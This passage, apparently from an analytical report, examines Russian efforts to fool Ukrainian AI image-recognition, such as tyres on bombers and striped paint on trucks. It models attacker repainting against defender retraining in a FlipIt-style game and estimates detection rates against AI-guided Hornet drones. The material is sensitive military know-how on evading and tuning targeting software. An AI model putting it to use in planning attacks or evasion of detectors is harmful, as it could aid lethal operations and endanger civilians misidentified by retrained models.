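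Costs determine how often each side should move. Suppose an update costs the defender the equivalent of five days of control, and repainting costs the attacker the equivalent of 20. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own pace, the defender updates every 40 days and the attacker repaints every 160. The attacker then has control an eighth of the time, but repainting costs as much as that control is worth. If the defender updates more often than every 40 days, the attacker does best to give up. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend that defenders make their own moves cheap enough to move at a pace that drives attackers out.

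Fast retraining would make attackers stop painting patterns on trucks only if the updates defeated those patterns. With a routine update every 14 days and no targeted fix, a new pattern would last 63 days on average if s, the probability that it survives an update, is 0.8. That is well above the 20 days needed to justify repainting. If s is 0.4, the pattern would last about 16 days, and the attacker would do better to stop.

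FlipIt has some of the same gaps as the simpler formulas. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which builds on the game, restates the rule that a player cannot control part of the resource, so FlipIt can't represent a pattern that fools only half the drones. Researchers have filled other gaps. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes versions with several resources, including one where the attacker needs all of them and another where any one is enough. The first is similar to the case of a truck that has to fool both a daylight camera and a thermal one.

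In the game, if the defender moves on a fixed schedule and the attacker learns when the last move was, the attacker can move immediately after each update and have control most of the time. Random intervals prevent this. For a drone maker, a fixed monthly release would be most dangerous if the other side had patterned covers in storage, because crews could change them within days of each update. The maker could vary its release dates, and the attacker would in any case need a way to find out when each update arrived.

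An attacker can also exploit what the defender has learned to expect. Furner describes how the RAF sent a decoy force towards Kiel on the night of 17–18 August 1944, and German fighters took off in large numbers to meet it. The next night, real bombers flew to Bremen over much the same area, and the Germans ignored them, thinking they were another decoy.

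## Tyres on bombers and striped trucks, 2023 to 2026

In Russia's two best-documented attempts to confuse image-recognition software, crews laid old tyres on bombers from 2023 and painted white stripes and swirls on supply trucks in 2026. No published evidence shows that anyone used a model to compute either pattern, so these cases provide little evidence about how well a crafted attack survives routine retraining. They are more useful for judging how fast a defender can retrain.

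### Tyres on the wings

The tyres appeared around August 2023. A satellite photograph from 28 August shows a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and along the top of its fuselage. The base is about 300 miles from Ukraine, and Ukrainian long-range drones had attacked it many times. Tyres later appeared on other kinds of aircraft too, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024).

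Some observers took the tyres for crude armour against small drones, but The War Zone thought they were more likely a defence against missiles that compare camera images with stored pictures of the target. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles, which find their targets with infrared cameras, and had begun using a version of its own Neptune missile that reportedly does the same. The War Zone's early report *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that tyres could break up an aircraft's infrared signature, but said nobody knew how well this worked.

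A missile of this kind may not contain a neural network to retrain. Its operators might instead load a newer picture of the bomber with the tyres on it. That could take much less time than retraining, but the picture would be out of date as soon as ground crews moved the tyres.

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, said at a public event on 13 September 2024 that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above if it has tyres on its wings. The transcript is CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). She was talking about software that sifts through large amounts of imagery, and in that passage she named no country and didn't mention missiles. The War Zone nevertheless reported her remark as confirmation of its theory. The remark is good evidence that tyres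 can confuse such software, but weaker evidence of why the Russians used them.

Moore complained mainly about slow updates. Her command's users might have a model that changed only twice a year, while the enemy had started covering things with tarpaulins or driving different vehicles. If retraining for tyres took six months, she said, the enemy could put something else on the wings the next day. Her side would then spend "inordinate amounts of time on computer vision with very little to gain".

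Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, paraphrases this as a warning about software programmers' time, but Moore wanted to depend less on programmers by letting a model's users label new pictures and retrain it themselves. Her command had picked five products from about 100 entries and planned to give them to five groups of users the next month, with no help from the vendors. She called the idea a hypothesis and said it might be wrong. Gregory Allen, who chaired the event, cited his colleague Kate Bondar's view that models in Ukraine need to change every week because Russian tactics do.

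Moore's example shows the limits of faster retraining. With a response time (D) of 180 days and a renewal time (R) of one day, the bombers would have cover 99 per cent of the time. If the defender cut D to a week, the bombers would still have cover 88 per cent of the time. Against an enemy who can change the covering that quickly, the defender would do better with a second sensor, or a model that can recognise a bomber whatever is on its wings.

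The Russians could plausibly change the covering on a parked bomber in a day, since the tyres have to come off before it flies anyway. Knowing when to change it is harder. If a missile misses, its seeker may have failed to recognise the bomber, or it may have had a navigation error or a mechanical fault, and the Russians may not be able to tell which.

Russian crews were apparently still using tyres in June 2025. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* credits Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's drone attack on bomber bases that month, with making them widely known. Nearly two years of use doesn't prove that the tyres stayed effective for that long, because they cost so little that crews have little reason to remove them. The attack was also a poor test of the missile theory because Ukraine used small drones.

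Russia also painted outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, probably so that software would mistake them for bombers. Retraining a model to recognise bombers under tyres would not have prevented that mistake.

### The Hornet and the supply roads

In 2026, Ukraine began using AI-assisted drones to attack trucks on supply routes far behind the front. The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* reports that the drones attacked cargo trucks, fuel tankers and railway cars as far as 150 miles back and cut off important roads to Crimea. The defence ministry said AI allowed such drones to operate despite heavy jamming, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026).

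Russian bloggers most often connect the paint with the Hornet, a polystyrene drone that reportedly costs $6,000. It comes from Perennial Autonomy, a US company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the company developed the guidance and targeting software itself. A Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) said that Hornets usually fly along the roads at about 200 metres and approach silently, often leaving no time to react.

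A drone's camera probably couldn't resolve a small printed patch from that height. The patches that Zhang and colleagues put on a Jeep stopped working above about 30 metres. Stripes that run the length of a truck are much larger, so the software is more likely to detect them while it is still searching.

Ukraine's Azov corps was publicising its attacks on supply routes by 16 April. A photograph of a striped truck had appeared on Telegram by 31 May, about six weeks later. That fits Samuel Bendett's estimate that both sides develop new drones and defences every two weeks to three months. The real interval could be longer or shorter, since neither date marks a first use.

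### Stripes and swirls

The striped truck was a KAMAZ, a common Russian make. www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), a Russian report from 31 May, said the paint scheme was meant to counter the Hornet's optics and covered almost the entire vehicle, including the wheels. By the next day, Newdick had found photographs of both KAMAZ and Ural trucks, some with roughly straight stripes and others with leaf-like swirls. The painters seem to have brushed or sprayed white over the standard dark green, and may have added black in places.

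The pattern looks like the work of crews with white paint, but a computed pattern could also have just two colours, so the photographs can't rule one out. The Russians would have had trouble computing a pattern against the Hornet, though. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that they captured and dismantled one without the software that makes it work. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* adds that they had collected the remains of many more. Unless one of those wrecks had a readable memory, they would have needed a surrogate model.

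RFE/RL suggested that the swirls might be the next step after the stripes. It is just as likely that two groups of crews improvised different designs at about the same time. Photographs of both were public by 1 June, and nobody had reported that the stripes were failing. The swirls show that a new design takes little time, but they can't be used to estimate R, which begins only when a pattern fails.

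### Why paint might confuse the software

De Cubber thinks a model trained to find Russian military vehicles would probably learn to look for forest-green paint and the letter Z, which Russian forces paint on their vehicles. White stripes disrupt the green and may hide the Z. He said the stripes would "certainly have an effect" on the detector if the training pictures contain no such patterns. Humphreys considers the trucks out of distribution and thinks the paint may work better than many people realise.

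Others are doubtful. SOFX's *Russia Revives WWI-Era Dazzle Camouflage on KamAZ Trucks* (2026) cites the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, which pointed out that First World War ships wore similar patterns to make their speed, direction and distance hard to judge. AI recognition doesn't use the same visual cues. That is a fair objection to the comparison with ships, but Humphreys's argument requires only that the trucks look unlike the ones in the training pictures.

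One of the Russian bloggers who publicised the paint doubted that it would affect modern algorithms and said only combat would show whether it worked, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). A striped truck still has wheels, a cab and a shadow, and it is still on a road. The paint might hardly affect a detector that relies mainly on those features. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows how much their detectors depend on colour.

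### Heat, and drones that look for stripes

The paint would be much less useful against a thermal camera. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that it would offer very little protection if a drone mainly detects heat. Defense Express went further and said the pattern would not affect thermal imaging at all. That may be slightly too strong, because dark paint gets hotter than white paint in bright sun, so the stripes could show up faintly. But the engine would still be hot, and at night the stripes would probably disappear in thermal images.

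The paint's effect also depends on how the software uses the thermal camera. If a drone carries one but its detector was trained only on daylight pictures, the paint could still hide the truck from the detector. Nick Reynolds, who studies land warfare at the British research institute RUSI, said the result would depend partly on how a drone combines its daylight and thermal cameras. He also wondered whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

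Paint that hides a truck from software makes it easier for people to spot. Newdick concludes that the patterns are useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera. He adds that developers could make things worse for the Russians by training drones to detect the stripes. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so the software could treat any striped vehicle as hostile.

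Training a model to target the stripes would be dangerous because civilians also use the roads where the Hornets look for targets. Marijan warned that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern might react to a logo on a civilian vehicle or printing on a building. Developers could reduce the danger by requiring the software to recognise both a military truck and the stripes, but it would then have to recognise the truck under the paint, which is the original problem.

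### Whether a person authorises every strike

The paint's effect depends on whether a person or software searches for the truck and decides to attack it, and the published statements conflict. Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike and remains "firmly in control". In July, Humphreys's Radionavigation Laboratory wrote that remote human operators still flew the battlefield drones, though it expected AI to take over more of the work soon.

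Janes describes the Hornet as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, and cites a source who said most Ukrainian Hornet strikes had used AI guidance and targeting. This doesn't necessarily contradict Brave1, because a drone may be able to attack by itself even if its crew never uses that ability, and "AI targeting" could mean that the software suggests a truck and a person approves it. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* describes such an arrangement, in which operators confirm or adjust targets that the software may have found.

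A claim from August is harder to reconcile with Brave1's "always". According to Small Wars Journal, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that drones in one test had full authority to select and kill targets without human oversight. Kyiv hasn't confirmed this and officially says it doesn't field such systems. A developer benefits from making the technology look advanced, and a government that takes part in UN talks on autonomous weapons has reason to deny using them. Even if Kokhanovskyy is right, one test doesn't show that crews routinely operate this way.

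Even if Brave1's statement is entirely true, the paint could still work by keeping the software from flagging a truck for approval. An analyst therefore needs to know what share of trucks a person finds by watching the video, and these statements don't include that figure.

The paint would matter most if drones searched for and attacked targets without human supervision. A mistake in retraining would also do the most harm then, because nobody would notice that the software had targeted a civilian vehicle such as a bread van.

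### What happened after June

In June, Euromaidan Press wrote that striped trucks were "increasingly appearing", but the evidence was photographs from the previous few days, and nobody had published a count. The Radionavigation Laboratory was still describing striped trucks in July. It is unclear whether the paint later spread, changed or disappeared, whether any developer retrained a model on it, or whether drones hit the trucks.

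The Under Reported War's *Issue 44* (2026), a strongly pro-Ukrainian newsletter covering 19 to 25 July, says that attacks on Russian trucks and tankers were growing every week. It gives a seven-day total of more than 3,500 destroyed or damaged, but doesn't mention the paint.

Rising losses don't show that the paint failed. Ukraine may have been sending more drones, and there is no way to tell how many of the trucks had stripes. A video of a drone hitting a striped truck wouldn't prove that the paint failed either, because a person might have spotted the truck instead of the software. Ukrainian units also have a reason to publish such a video and no reason to publish one in which their software missed a truck.

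The newsletter also reports that Russian military trucks had begun travelling in convoys, which would make the paint less useful. If the software found a striped truck 30 per cent of the time, and each detection were independent, it would find at least one truck in a striped convoy of four 76 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since paint that hides one truck is likely to hide similar ones beside it. But an operator who looked at one detected truck would see the others, so a single unpainted truck could reveal the whole convoy.

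### Applying the estimates to the striped trucks

The earlier estimate of D for a Ukrainian fleet was 13 to 140 days, which included up to 60 days for noticing the problem. Developers could see the stripes on social media almost immediately. Allowing two days for noticing at both ends of the range gives 13 to 82 days. Counting from 31 May, most searching drones would have been able to recognise the original stripes by some date between 13 June and 21 August.

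A shortage of pictures could have delayed retraining. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, told France 24 that Ukraine could update its algorithms once it had encountered enough painted trucks. Humphreys's thousands of images might mean 3,000, which would take about 150 ten-second clips. If drones filmed 500 trucks a day and one in a hundred had stripes, collecting the clips would take a month and lengthen the fast case from 13 days to 40. If one in ten had stripes, collecting them would take three days. Developers could avoid much of the wait by digitally painting stripes onto trucks in pictures they already had.

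The Hornet's software comes from an American company. That company could retrain the model quickly only if it could use Ukraine's training-data platforms or had enough footage of its own. No public source describes how it updates Hornets that are already in Ukraine.

The Russians can replace an improvised paint scheme faster than a computed pattern, especially if each crew repaints its own truck. If finding and applying the paint took two days, and noticing that the old scheme had failed took five to 90 days, as estimated earlier, R would be seven to 92 days, most of it spent noticing the failure.

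The next table combines these ranges. It assumes that the software finds 70 per cent of plain trucks and 30 per cent of trucks with working paint. It also assumes that once developers know a pattern, they train the software to look for it, so the software finds 90 per cent of trucks whose paint has stopped working.

| D (days) | R (days) | Share of time with cover | Painted trucks found, on average |
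|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 7 | 65% | 51% |
| 13 | 92 | 12% | 83% |
| 82 | 7 | 92% | 35% |
| 82 | 92 | 47% | 62% |

In the second row, the paint does more harm than good, because the software would have found only 70 per cent of plain trucks. On these assumptions, the paint helps only if it works more than a third of the time. Russian crews who weren't sure whether their stripes still worked might be better off painting over them after a few weeks.

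If both sides were as fast as in the first row, the Russians would have introduced a new scheme every 20 days and been on their tenth by early December 2026. If both were as slow as in the last row, the Russians would have introduced their second only in late November. Dated photographs of trucks from that autumn could help to distinguish these cases, although crews might also change designs for no particular reason or stop using paint.

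All of this assumes that each new scheme confuses the retrained model. Developers who trained on many random stripes and swirls at once might defeat the next few schemes before anyone painted them. D would then be close to zero for those schemes, and repainting quickly wouldn't help. Newdick notes that it's unclear how hard it would be to make software handle endlessly varied patterns.

### The missing inputs

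Most of the inputs needed for a firm estimate are unknown, though both armies could find out some of them.

| Unknown input | Why it matters | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| How much the paint lowers detection | If the answer is hardly at all, D and R don't matter | The drone's developer, from recorded video |
| Share of trucks that only software searches for | Paint can't hide a truck from a person watching the video | Ukrainian drone units |
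| Share of searching drones that detect heat | Paint offers those drones' targets little protection | Ukrainian drone units and manufacturers |
| Date of the first retraining on stripes, if any | Needed to measure D | The developer |
| How quickly updates reach drones in the field | D ends only when most searching drones have the new model | The developer and the units |
| Number of painted trucks | Sets how quickly training pictures accumulate | Either army |
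| When the Russians learn that a scheme has failed | Makes up most of R | The Russian army |
| Loss rates of painted and plain trucks on the same roads | The most direct measure of whether the paint helps | The Russian army, if it keeps records |

The table omits the survival rate, s, because it matters less for improvised paint. An ordinary model update is unlikely to defeat such paint unless the training pictures include painted trucks.
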